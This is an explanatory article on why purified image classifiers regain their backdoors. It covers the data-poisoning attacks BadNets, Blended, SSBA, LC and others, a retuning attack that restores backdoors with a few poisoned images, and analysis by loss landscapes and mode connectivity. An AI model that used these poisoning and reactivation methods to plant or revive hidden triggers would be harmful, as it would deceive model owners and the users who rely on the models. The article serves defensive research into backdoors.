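# Why purified image classifiers can regain their backdoors: explanations from loss landscapes and mode connectivity

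## Backdoors, purification and paths between trained networks

A backdoor in an image classifier is a learned rule that assigns any image containing a certain mark, the trigger, to a class chosen by an attacker. The classifier behaves normally on images without the trigger, so its owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might label every sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it, which it labels "speed limit".

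An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it from the finished model by purification, which means changing the trained weights, usually with a small set of clean images, until the trigger seems to stop working. Purification does well by the usual measure, but the retuning attack, which briefly trains the purified model further using a few poisoned images, often brings the backdoor back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the purified weights being too close to the backdoored ones along a path that joins the two. The idea of such a path comes from research on loss landscapes, which developed separately from security research.

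### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

A classifier computes one score per class for each image and outputs the class with the highest score. Its weights, often millions of numbers, determine the scores. Training uses the labels as given, correct or not, and adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the labeled class scores low compared with the others.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, exploited that gap. They added images with a small mark and a label of their choosing to the training set, and the network learned the mark along with everything else. If p is the poisoning rate (the share of training images that carry the trigger), the network minimizes

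training loss = (1 − p) · clean loss + p · backdoor loss

Clean loss is the average loss on clean images with their true labels. Backdoor loss is the average loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. A large network has enough capacity to make both small at once. The trigger is also unusually easy to learn because it always predicts the same class, so p can be low.

Backdoor attacks are measured by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger, and by the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%, so a user who checks the model on held-out images will accept it. They also found early evidence that backdoors can persist through retraining. After they retrained a backdoored classifier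 of US signs to recognize Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, reached an ASR above 90% on a face recognition system with only about 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000. Research on purification mostly uses much higher poisoning rates. Min and colleagues used a rate of 5% by default, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ResNet-18 (a standard image network). Their four attacks reached an ASR between 96% and 100% with clean accuracy between 94.0% and 94.9%, compared with 95.1% for the same network trained without poison.

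Eight attacks recur in the experiments on purified models. They differ in what the trigger looks like and in whether the attacker falsifies labels:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image and changes the label. In the tests of Min and colleagues the patch is a 3×3 checkerboard in the lower right corner.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image and changes the label.
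- SSBA, the attack of *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), gives every image its own invisible trigger, where BadNets and Blended reuse one.
- WaNet adds nothing to the image and bends it slightly with a smooth warp. Its attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data.
- The label-consistent attack (LC) keeps every label plausible. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, made the poisoned images hard to recognize, so that the network leans on the trigger, which is easier to learn.
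- SIG lays faint wave-shaped stripes over images of the attacker's class and leaves their labels alone.
- Refool adds a reflection, as if the camera had pointed through a window. In its original form it too leaves the labels alone.
- Narcissus computes a faint pattern that a substitute model treats as strong evidence for the attacker's class, and adds it to a few correctly labeled images of that class.

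The formula above needs a correction for attacks that leave the labels unchanged. In these attacks, the poisoned training images belong to the attacker's target class, and the backdoor takes effect only later, when the trigger appears on an image from another class.

### What purification assumes

Some defenses work during training to keep the network from learning the trigger. Min and colleagues set these aside because they tend to reduce accuracy and can make training require much more computation. Purification starts after training, when the defender has a finished model, perhaps from a public repository, and a small set of clean, correctly labeled images. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target class.

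The defender wants clean loss to stay low and backdoor loss to become high, but can measure only clean loss. Computing backdoor loss requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. (Researchers can report the ASR of a purified model because they planted the backdoor themselves and kept the trigger.) A purification method therefore needs a substitute for backdoor loss, and the standard methods differ mostly in which substitute they use.

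Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) searches for neurons that cause clean images to be misclassified when their weights are changed slightly in the worst direction, and it switches those neurons off. I-BAU alternates between finding one small perturbation that spoils the model's output on many images and updating the weights to resist it. Feature shift tuning (FST) continues training on clean images while pushing the weights of the last layer away from their backdoored values, which forces the earlier layers to supply different features. FT-SAM also continues training on clean images, with an optimizer that favors weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss.

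BTI-DBF goes after the trigger itself. It is a method of trigger inversion, meaning that it reconstructs an approximate trigger from the backdoored model. It separates the internal features that clean images need from the remaining ones and trains a generator to alter only the remaining ones. It then fine-tunes the model on the generated images with correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights someone has already trained.)

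Judged only by attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, all five methods appeared to remove the backdoors in the CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning. They brought the ASR of all four attacks below 6%, and none reduced clean accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points.

Min and colleagues also tested purification with the true trigger, as a reference method that no real defender could use. They stamped the real trigger on 10% of the clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned for 20 passes over the data. Training can then target the backdoor behavior directly, whereas the other methods have to estimate it, so this method shows what purification could achieve with perfect information.

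### Loss landscapes and the paths across them

A network's weights define one point in a space with millions of dimensions. The loss landscape gives each point a height equal to the loss of the network with those weights. This loss also depends on the images used to measure it. Clean loss and backdoor loss are therefore different landscapes over the same space, and a path that is flat in one can be steep in the other.

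The simplest path between two networks of the same design is a straight line. With w₀ for the backdoored weights and w₁ for the purified weights, linear interpolation gives

w(t) = (1 − t) · w₀ + t · w₁, for t from 0 to 1

Each weight moves separately from its old value to its new one. Every point on the way is a complete network that can classify images, though it may do so badly. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how badly with the barrier height:

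barrier height = highest error on the path − average error of its two ends

They evaluated 30 evenly spaced points and treated anything under 2% as no barrier. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives the same definition for loss and adds the condition that the two ends should have about the same loss. That condition holds for clean loss but not for backdoor loss. Suppose the error on the backdoor task climbs steadily from 0% at the backdoored model to 100% at the purified one. The formula gives a barrier height of 50 points, although a real barrier rises above both ends and this path never rises above the purified end.

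Until 2018 the evidence from straight lines suggested that good solutions sit in separate valleys. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and checked the line between them. For the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, test error in the middle of the line reached 90%, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes. Then they let the path bend. Their quadratic Bézier curve uses three points, the two trained networks and one adjustable point θ:

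φ(t) = (1 − t)² · w₀ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₁

The curve bends toward θ without passing through it, and its midpoint is ¼w₀ + ½θ + ¼w₁. To find a good θ, Garipov and colleagues kept the ends fixed and repeatedly picked a random t, computed the training loss of the network φ(t), and moved θ in the direction that lowered the loss. Because θ has weight 2t(1 − t) in the formula, it moves most when t is near ½ and hardly at all when t is near 0 or 1. Loss and error were nearly constant along the finished curves.

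Researchers construct such a curve, and many different curves can connect the same two networks. When the same group trained two paths, each with a single corner, between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, the corners ended up 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. The images used to train the curve also matter, because the curve has low loss only in the landscape in which it was optimized.

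Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result with a method from molecular physics. They looked for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. Their algorithm places a chain of networks between two solutions, moves each one toward lower loss at right angles to the chain, and adds more networks where the loss between neighbors is still too high. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, test error rose from 8.5% at the ends to 8.9% at the worst point. The rise was larger for small networks (21.4% to 23.6% for the smallest), and barriers shrank as networks grew deeper and wider. The existence of low-loss paths between separately trained solutions is called mode connectivity.

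A straight line can also connect two networks without a barrier if they share enough of their training. Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random order of images. Copies made at the start of training mostly ended up with a high barrier between them. Copies made after 3% of training (ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10) or 20% (ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet) had none.

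The result closest to purification concerns fine-tuning. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network twice on a new set of images and found no barrier on the straight line between the two fine-tuned networks. Networks trained from random weights did have a barrier between them, even when both started from the same weights. On a set of ordinary photographs, the fine-tuned network ended at a distance of 165 from its pretrained weights, compared with 797 for a network trained from scratch.

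They also defined "basin" precisely, as a convex region in which the loss hardly varies and outside which it rises. In a convex region, the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. For the photographs, the region around a pair of fine-tuned networks had an average test error of 21.1%, and points within it differed from that figure by no more than about 0.4 percentage points on average. They required convexity deliberately, because if curved paths join nearly all good networks, a definition that allowed curves would put nearly all of them in one basin and so would not distinguish between them.

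The same pattern has held in newer and larger models. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a substantial loss barrier on the straight line between separately trained GPT-2 language models, but also found low-loss paths around it.

### Three claims about the same two models

A purified model is usually a fine-tuned model whose starting point happens to contain a backdoor. It is natural to carry the results above over to it, but doing so tends to run three claims together:

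1. The purified weights are near the backdoored weights.
2. Clean loss stays low on the line between them.
3. Backdoor loss stays low on the line between them.

Distance in weight space is a poor guide to what a network does. As Crisostomi explains, reordering the neurons inside a layer, and the connections of the next layer to match, leaves the network's output exactly the same. A layer of 64 neurons alone has about 10⁸⁹ orderings. Reordering the neurons of a backdoored network can move its weights far from the original and leave the backdoor intact. Conversely, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the backdoor if it alters the ones that the trigger depends on. Distance from w₀ is therefore evidence about the backdoor only when combined with some account of direction.

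Low clean loss along the line is expected from the fine-tuning results, with or without a backdoor, so it is not by itself evidence that the backdoor survived. But it does mean that a model could drift from w₁ all the way back to w₀ with little loss of clean accuracy, and an owner testing on clean images would not notice.

Backdoor loss must rise somewhere along the line, because if it stayed low all the way to t = 1, purification would have failed by the ordinary measure. The claim therefore only makes sense if it is about where the loss rises. If the loss rises soon after t = 0, most of the line is free of the backdoor and the purified model has a wide margin. If it rises only just before t = 1, the purified model passes the ASR test but is very close to networks that fail it.

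In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define connectivity relative to a dataset, then test whether it survives when one attribute of the images changes. This gives a clear way to distinguish clean loss from backdoor loss. In one experiment, they added a 3×3 box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position revealed the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes relied on the picture. Curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network were easy to find, but straight ones were not, even after reordering neurons. Performance along the paths dropped when the boxes were randomized or the pictures were swapped.

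The box resembles the BadNets patch, but it appears on images of every class, whereas a trigger is associated with only one. Lubana and colleagues argue from their results that a barrier on the straight line between two networks implies that they rely on different features. They warn that plain fine-tuning may leave a network's reliance on a spurious cue in place, because it usually yields a network with no barrier to its starting point.

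A loss barrier between two networks implies that they differ, but networks can also differ without one. The loss on clean images can stay constant along the straight line between two networks that respond to a trigger in opposite ways, because clean images don't contain the trigger.

### A toy model with one adjustable score

For example, suppose that on a triggered image the true class always scores 4, the attacker's class scores b, and every other class scores below 4. The network outputs the attacker's class when b is above 4. Scores on clean images don't depend on b, so changing b doesn't change the clean loss.

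The backdoored model has b = 10. One purification method lowers b to 3.5 and another lowers it to 0. With the usual cross-entropy loss, backdoor loss is ln(1 + e^(4 − b)), which gives:

| Model | b | ASR | Backdoor loss | Rise in b that restores the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 100% | 0.002 | none needed |
| Purified, shallow | 3.5 | 0% | 0.97 | just over 0.5 |
| Purified, deep | 0 | 0% | 4.02 | just over 4 |

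Both purified models have an ASR of zero because ASR depends only on which score is higher. Clean accuracy does not distinguish them either. Their backdoor losses differ, but computing backdoor loss requires the trigger.

The toy model assumes that clean loss is flat along b. In a real network, no single weight corresponds to b, and the weights that produce the attacker's score on triggered images also affect the outputs on clean ones, so this flatness has to be measured. Real images also differ from one another, so ASR would climb gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100% as it does in the toy model.

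Within those limits, the toy example shows where on the line the backdoor stops working. For the shallow model, the line runs from b = 10 to b = 3.5 and the score is 10 − 6.5t. The score stays above 4 until t is about 0.92, so the backdoor is inactive only on the last 8% of the line. For the deep model, the line runs from b = 10 to b = 0 and the score drops to 4 at t = 0.6, so the backdoor is inactive on the last 40%. Clean loss is flat on both lines.

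## How a few poisoned images bring the backdoor back

The two purified networks in the toy model differ in how far the attacker's score b has to rise before the trigger works again. Someone who has the trigger can measure that distance by training each network on a triggered image with the attacker's label and counting the steps. Each step of gradient descent raises b by the step size times the steepness of the backdoor loss at b, which is 1/(1 + e^(b − 4)). With a step size of 0.5, the shallow network's score rises from 3.5 to 3.81 to 4.08, so its backdoor returns after two steps. The deep network's score starts at 0, so its backdoor takes ten steps to return.

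The result depends on when the training stops. After five steps, the ASR is 100% for the shallow network and still 0% for the deep one. After ten steps, it is 100% for both, and it would also be 100% for a network that never had a backdoor and started from b = 0. The retuning attack applies this test to real networks, where nobody can read b directly. It has the same weakness, because any network learns the trigger with too much retraining.

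### Five passes over 1,000 images

Min and colleagues retuned each purified CIFAR-10 model for five epochs (passes over the data) on 1,000 images, a set 2% the size of the original training set. Few of these images were poisoned: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The rest were clean training images with correct labels. Training on the poisoned images alone would have lowered accuracy on clean images, which would have revealed the attack.

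Retuning exposes the network to far less poisoned data than the original attack did. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the CIFAR-10 training set contains 2,500 poisoned images, and 100 passes through them make 250,000 presentations. Retuning presents five BadNets images five times each, for a total of 25. If so few presentations restore the backdoor, most of it was probably still in the weights after purification.

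That inference needs a comparison, because a trigger is easy to learn and 25 presentations might be enough for any network. Min and colleagues therefore retuned a network that they had trained on CIFAR-10 without any poison, to see how much of the backdoor a network can learn from scratch from the poisoned images. They also retuned a backdoored network that had been purified with the true trigger, to see whether a network that once had the backdoor must always relearn it quickly.

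### Results on ResNet-18

The table gives the attack success rate in percent before and after retuning, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model | BadNets (5 images) | Blended (1 image) | SSBA (10 images) | LC (2 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Purified with the true trigger | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
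| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.80 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

On BadNets, retuning with five images returned the attack success rate (ASR) to 100% for all five purification methods, while the same images left the never-backdoored network at 0.20%. Of the twenty combinations of method and attack, ANP on Blended showed the weakest recovery, but a single poisoned image still raised its ASR from 0.30% to about 55%. Averaged over the four attacks, the ASR after retuning ranged from 84% for ANP to 98% for I-BAU.

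The ASR before retuning did not predict the ASR after it. BTI-DBF had reduced the ASR for Blended to exactly 0%, the lowest in the table, but it rebounded to 99.8%. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor's return either. It fell by at most 1.4 percentage points in the models from the five methods, and in the I-BAU models it rose on all four attacks, so an owner who checked only clean accuracy would have mistaken the retuning for a small improvement.

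Purification with the true trigger held up in every column, so a network that once had a backdoor does not always relearn it at once. Training on the trigger might have made the network actively resistant to it, though, and its low figures would then be weak evidence that the backdoor had been removed. A resistant network should consistently beat one that never had a backdoor. This one does better on Blended and LC but slightly worse on BadNets and SSBA, which suggests the two networks are in about the same condition.

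The experiments by Min and colleagues indicate that a low ASR after purification does not mean the learned backdoor features are truly gone. A purified model can have an ASR near zero, yet a few poisoned images can restore its old behavior. Someone who reads only the abstract could conclude the opposite, because Min and colleagues ask there whether a low ASR means the features are gone and announce "an affirmative answer". This is a slip, and it remains in the conference version.

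### Why so few images

Min and colleagues explain that ten BadNets images in place of five would significantly raise the ASR of a clean model as well. The comparison would then be worthless, like the toy test after ten steps. The number of poisoned images therefore differs by attack. It has to stay below the point where a network without a backdoor starts to pick up the trigger, and that point comes sooner for some triggers than for others. Blended seems to be close to it even with one image, since the never-backdoored network reached 8.12%. (Min and colleagues made its trigger twice as strong at test time as in the original training.)

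This choice is reasonable, but it affects what the 100% and the 0.20% mean. They compare two networks trained on the same number of poisoned images, chosen so that the clean network learns almost nothing. With twice as many images, the clean network learns the backdoor too. Purification therefore leaves the network with a head start, but testing only one number of images doesn't show how large it is. Plotting ASR against the number of poisoned images for both purified and clean networks would show whether the clean network needs twice as many images to catch up or fifty times as many.

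The control's ASR after retuning also varies between experiments. On Blended, the never-backdoored ResNet-18 reached 8.12% in the experiments with 5% poisoning and 2.77% in those with 1%, although its clean accuracy and its ASR before retuning were identical in both. A difference of five points between two retuned models therefore means little. The gaps between the purified models and the control in the table above are much larger, with nearly all above 65 points and the smallest at 47.

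### Other networks, datasets and poisoning rates

Min and colleagues repeated the experiment with poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, with two other networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161), and with two datasets that have more classes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Including the first setting, there were 111 combinations of purification method, attack and setting, and the ASR after retuning was above 50% in 96 of them. The ASR was at most 8.12% for networks that had never been backdoored and at most 6.28% for networks purified with the true trigger.

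The count leaves out cases where a method failed to remove the backdoor in the first place, such as ANP against BadNets on DenseNet-161 and most methods against LC at 1% poisoning. Including them would make purification look worse. For ANP, Min and colleagues also tried a range of pruning thresholds and kept the result that combined a low ASR with high clean accuracy. A real defender couldn't choose a threshold this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

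On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The tuning sets, of 1,000 and 2,000 images, contained more poisoned images: 25 for BadNets, 10 for Blended and 35 for SSBA. Networks purified with FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF ended with attack success rates between 38% and 100%, compared with at most 2.72% for networks that had never been backdoored.

At 1% poisoning, a moderate ASR after retuning can still mean that the backdoor has fully recovered. The SSBA backdoor had an ASR of only 79.98% before purification. FST reduced it to 0.13%, and retuning raised it back to 80.23%.

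In five of the 111 combinations, the ASR stayed below 25% after retuning. The last column of this table gives the result for the same method and attack in the main setting, ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning. All figures are percentages.

| Method and attack | Setting | ASR before → after | Never-backdoored network, after | Same pair in the main setting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP, Blended | ResNet-18, 1% poisoning | 0.29 → 0.82 | 2.77 | 54.93 |
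| FT-SAM, LC | DenseNet-161, 5% | 2.52 → 12.23 | 4.44 | 97.91 |
| I-BAU, BadNets | ResNet-50, 5% | 1.23 → 17.94 | 4.10 | 100 |
| FT-SAM, LC | ResNet-50, 5% | 3.73 → 17.96 | 4.44 | 97.91 |
| I-BAU, LC | ResNet-50, 5% | 3.91 → 23.73 | 4.44 | 99.29 |

Too small a dose probably doesn't explain the results in these settings, because small doses restored the backdoor in models purified by other methods. One Blended image at 1% poisoning brought the FST and I-BAU models back to 99.9%, and five BadNets images brought the BTI-DBF model on ResNet-50 back to 100%. So these five models seem to have lost more of the backdoor than those purified by other methods, and ANP on Blended is even below the control.

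But this success depends on the poisoning rate and the model architecture. For ANP on Blended, the ASR after retuning rises from 0.82% at 1% poisoning to 54.93% at 5% and 76.96% at 10%. On BadNets, I-BAU resists retuning with ResNet-50 but fails completely with ResNet-18. The ASR before retuning was low in all these cases, so a defender with only clean images could not have known which models would regain their backdoors.

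Fast relearning shows that something useful to the backdoor survived, but not what it is. The network might still contain the whole rule at reduced strength. Or it might still detect the trigger in its early layers and have lost only the link from there to the attacker's class, which a few examples would be enough to restore. In 2025, *Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* reported the same weakness in existing methods, called it re-injection, and attributed it to leftover shortcuts and the ease of transferring labels. Min and colleagues interpolated between the backdoored and purified weights and located the difference between the true-trigger method and the others along that line.

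### When the attacker cannot retrain the model

Retuning requires someone to change the purified model's weights. Min and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for an attacker and use it mainly as a test. It is plausible in some cases, though, because people do fine-tune finished models on their own images, and five poisoned images in a thousand are easy to miss. An attacker who prepares the model in advance may not even need poisoned images in the fine-tuning data. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) built models that behave normally when the trigger is present and become backdoored once their user fine-tunes them on clean data.

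Min and colleagues developed a query-based variant to test purified models with their weights frozen. It slightly changes each triggered image to try to make the purified model respond as a retuned copy would. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, this raised the ASR of the purified models by an average of 66.13 percentage points.

This test fills a gap in the retuning evidence. Five epochs of training change the weights, so retuning could have quickly built a new backdoor from whatever features were available. Frozen weights rule that out, so if the purified model assigns the image to the attacker's class, the route from image to class already existed.

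But such routes exist in every image classifier. Small, carefully computed changes to an image, known as adversarial perturbations, can make even a network without a backdoor give almost any answer. The first version of Min and colleagues' method also worked on a clean model, so they added a term that penalized changes that fooled a network without the backdoor. They used the model purified with the true trigger to stand in for such a network.

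With this term in place, the ASR on a never-backdoored model stayed low. It also stayed low when Min and colleagues applied the same kind of perturbation to clean images and tested the purified models on them, so the perturbation needs the trigger to work. They conclude that it reflects the weight changes that bring the backdoor back and is not an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

The conclusion is plausible, but the clean-model control is weak. The method searches for changes that fail on a model without the backdoor, so a low success rate on another such model is partly a product of the search. Still, the search does find changes that depend on the trigger and work on purified models but fail on clean ones, which would be hard to explain if purification had made the two kinds of model alike.

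The variant is a more limited practical threat because preparing it requires a retuned copy of a purified model. When Min and colleagues prepared it against one purification method and tried it on models purified by the others, the average ASR was 32.1%. They left the methods that had resisted retuning out of the additional settings, so the variant provides no independent check on those exceptions.

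### Backdoor activity inside defended models

Both of these tests measure a network's predictions. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) instead examines the network's intermediate layers when it processes triggered images. Its backdoor existence coefficient measures how much a defended model's internal response to the trigger still resembles that of the original backdoored model. Calculating it requires three networks: the backdoored one (A), the defended one (D) and a clean one trained without poisoned images (C).

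Zhu and colleagues start the calculation by finding the neurons in each layer of A that are most involved in the backdoor, judged by how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger is present. They then run the same triggered images through all three networks and record the activations at those positions in each.

To compare two sets of activations they use centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA works out how similar every pair of images looks to the chosen neurons, and then measures how well the two patterns of similarity agree. The result is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Writing S(D, A) for the CKA between the defended and the backdoored network in one layer, the coefficient is

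BEC = average over all layers of [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)]

S(A, A) is always 1, so the backdoored network gets a coefficient of 1 and the clean network gets 0. Suppose that in one layer, the CKA with the backdoored network is 0.85 for the defended network and 0.60 for the clean one. That layer contributes (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.625, so by this measure the defended network has kept about five eighths of what distinguishes the backdoored network from the clean one.

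The average weights every layer equally, including those where the clean and backdoored networks hardly differ. If the clean network already has a CKA of 0.95 in such a layer, a defended network at 0.97 contributes 0.4, even though the two CKAs differ by only 0.02. Small random variations in these layers are magnified in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues tested six defenses against seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave the defender 5% of the training data as clean images. Two older defenses, Neural Cleanse and neural attention distillation, left average ASRs of 57% and 29% respectively on CIFAR-10, so the backdoor still worked in many of those models. The other four brought the average below 7%. Three of them also appear in the retuning experiments. The fourth is shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), which trains the model against adversarial perturbations that fool both the backdoored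 and the purified model.

Zhu and colleagues plot the coefficients and rank the defenses in words. They describe the coefficients as remaining significantly high even where the ASR is close to zero. The table shows their ranking alongside two averages over the seven attacks, for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the ASR after they used full access to the defended model's weights to search for a small change to the trigger.

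| Defense | ASR after defense | Backdoor existence coefficient | ASR with the altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.80% | relatively low | 84.77% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | relatively low | 95.97% |
| SAU | 2.09% | relatively low | 91.48% |
| FST | 2.40% | notably high | 96.49% |

SAU and FST have almost the same ASR, but SAU's coefficient is at the low end of the range and FST's is at the high end. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the three defenses with low coefficients work similarly to adversarial training, whereas FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by reinitializing layers. That fits the design of FST, which acts most directly on the last layer. If the earlier layers respond to the trigger much as before and only the last layer keeps that response from affecting the prediction, the ASR will be low and the coefficient high.

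The coefficient is still in use. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, from June 2026, applies it to a claim of "complete unlearning".

### What similar activations can prove

A high coefficient shows that, in the neurons most involved in the backdoor, the defended network still responds to triggered images more like the backdoored network than the clean one. This can be true even when the ASR is low. For a defense such as FST, a high coefficient indicates where more work is needed. It does not show that those activations could still produce the attacker's answer, which has to be tested with an intervention.

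Zhu and colleagues did intervene, with the altered triggers in the last column of the table. On average these raised the ASR by 76.94 percentage points over the defended models' starting level, and by 42.95 points when the attacker could only query the model. They then ran the same search on clean models:

| Network and dataset | Clean model | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
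| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting of the main results, a network with no backdoor reaches 85%. Most of the apparent reactivation is therefore the ordinary vulnerability of image classifiers to adversarial perturbations, and only the remaining nine points can count as evidence of a surviving backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap is 31 points. Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude from these figures that defended models are more fragile than clean ones, but an average gain of 77 points greatly overstates how much of that fragility comes from the backdoor.

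In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues support their case by reporting that the altered trigger activates the network in much the same way as the original trigger, and that both differ significantly from a general adversarial perturbation that does not start from the trigger. Starting from the trigger also made the search easier and faster. If the trigger were just another pattern to the defended network, starting from it should not help the search.

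Zhu and colleagues also found that, for most attacks, defenses with a higher coefficient had a higher ASR with the altered trigger. With six defenses, each correlation is based on at most six points. The differences in ASR are also small. Of the four successful defenses, only I-BAU averages below 90%, because the altered trigger reached just 21.78% on one attack, Input-Aware. Over the other six attacks, I-BAU averages 95%, about the same as FT-SAM and FST.

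Using the clean network as the zero point creates another problem. The defended network started from the backdoored weights, so a neuron at a given position usually has roughly the same function in the defended and backdoored networks. The clean network was trained separately, and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, as Crisostomi's example of reordering shows. The positions picked out in the backdoored network may therefore correspond to quite different features in the clean one. Part of a high coefficient could then reflect only that the defended network started from the backdoored weights, which is true of any model fine-tuned from them, whether or not its backdoor survived.

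A model purified with the true trigger would be a good test of whether the measure detects the backdoor rather than shared ancestry. It has the same ancestry as the other models, but it resists retuning. A coefficient near zero would mean that the measure detects the backdoor, while a high one would mean that ancestry accounts for much of the coefficient in the other models too. Ancestry raises the coefficient, so it is less of a problem for interpreting a low value, which the claim in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) requires.

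A low coefficient does not seem to guarantee that a model will resist retuning, however. In Min and colleagues' tests of ResNet-18 models at 10% poisoning, the rate that Zhu and colleagues used, the average ASR after retuning was 99% with I-BAU, 92% with FST and 78% with FT-SAM. The backdoor returned most fully with I-BAU, even though its coefficient was relatively low and FST's was notably high. The two groups used different attacks and slightly different networks, so the order might change in a direct comparison. Still, a defense can evidently change the activations a good deal and leave a model that relearns the backdoor from a few images.

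## What lies between the backdoored and the purified weights

Every purified model in the retuning tests starts with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, but only those purified with the true trigger reliably stay there. To find out why, Min and colleagues examined the straight line between the weights of each purified model and those of the backdoored model it came from. They tested networks along that line with triggered images to see where the backdoor stops working.

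### Backdoor error along the line

The measurement follows Frankle and colleagues and Neyshabur and colleagues. With w₀ for the backdoored weights and w₁ for the purified ones, the error at position t is

E(t) = test error of the network with weights (1 − t) · w₀ + t · w₁

Min and colleagues computed the backdoor error on triggered test images labeled with the attacker's class. Any other answer counts as an error, so the backdoor error equals 1 − ASR. It is near 0% at t = 0, where the backdoor works, and near 100% at t = 1.

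They call the line the "backdoor-connected path". A straight line exists between any two networks of the same design, so only the change in error along it is informative.

A high backdoor error can also come from a network that has stopped working altogether. Networks halfway between two separately trained ones often guess at random, which gives a backdoor error of 90% with ten classes, so clean error needs checking too. Min and colleagues checked it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning and found almost no rise anywhere on the line, for any purification method. General failure therefore doesn't explain the backdoor error of the networks in between.

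The methods differ on triggered images. As the weights move from the purified end toward the backdoored end, the ordinary purified models regain an ASR of more than 20% once t is below 0.5. The model purified with the true trigger still has an ASR of 2% or less at that point. Its backdoor error stays high until t falls below about 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored weights. These figures are averages over the attacks.

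Min and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the weights of the true-trigger model and those of each model purified by another method. Backdoor error stayed high along every line, so the backdoor did not return in any of these mixtures.

They conclude that ordinary purification stops too early, at a solution that has a low ASR but is "still close to the backdoored model" along the path. Purification with the true trigger moves the model further from the backdoored one, which makes it harder for retuning to restore the backdoor.

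"Close" is relative here, since an ASR of just over 20% at the halfway point would mean that the model still assigns nearly four fifths of triggered images to classes other than the attacker's. Such a model is well short of the worst case, in which the backdoor returns as soon as t drops slightly below 1. But "more than 20%" sets no upper limit, so some methods may do much worse. The evidence indicates that ordinary methods leave a smaller margin than purification with the true trigger does, and the retuning results suggest that this margin is too small.

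### Connected on clean images, separate on triggered ones

Min and colleagues describe the backdoored and purified models as lying in two distinct basins joined by a path. The basins and the path refer to different images.

The backdoored and purified models are connected on clean images and, by the test of Neyshabur and colleagues, share a basin of clean error. They are separate on triggered images, where the error goes from one extreme to the other between the two sets of weights.

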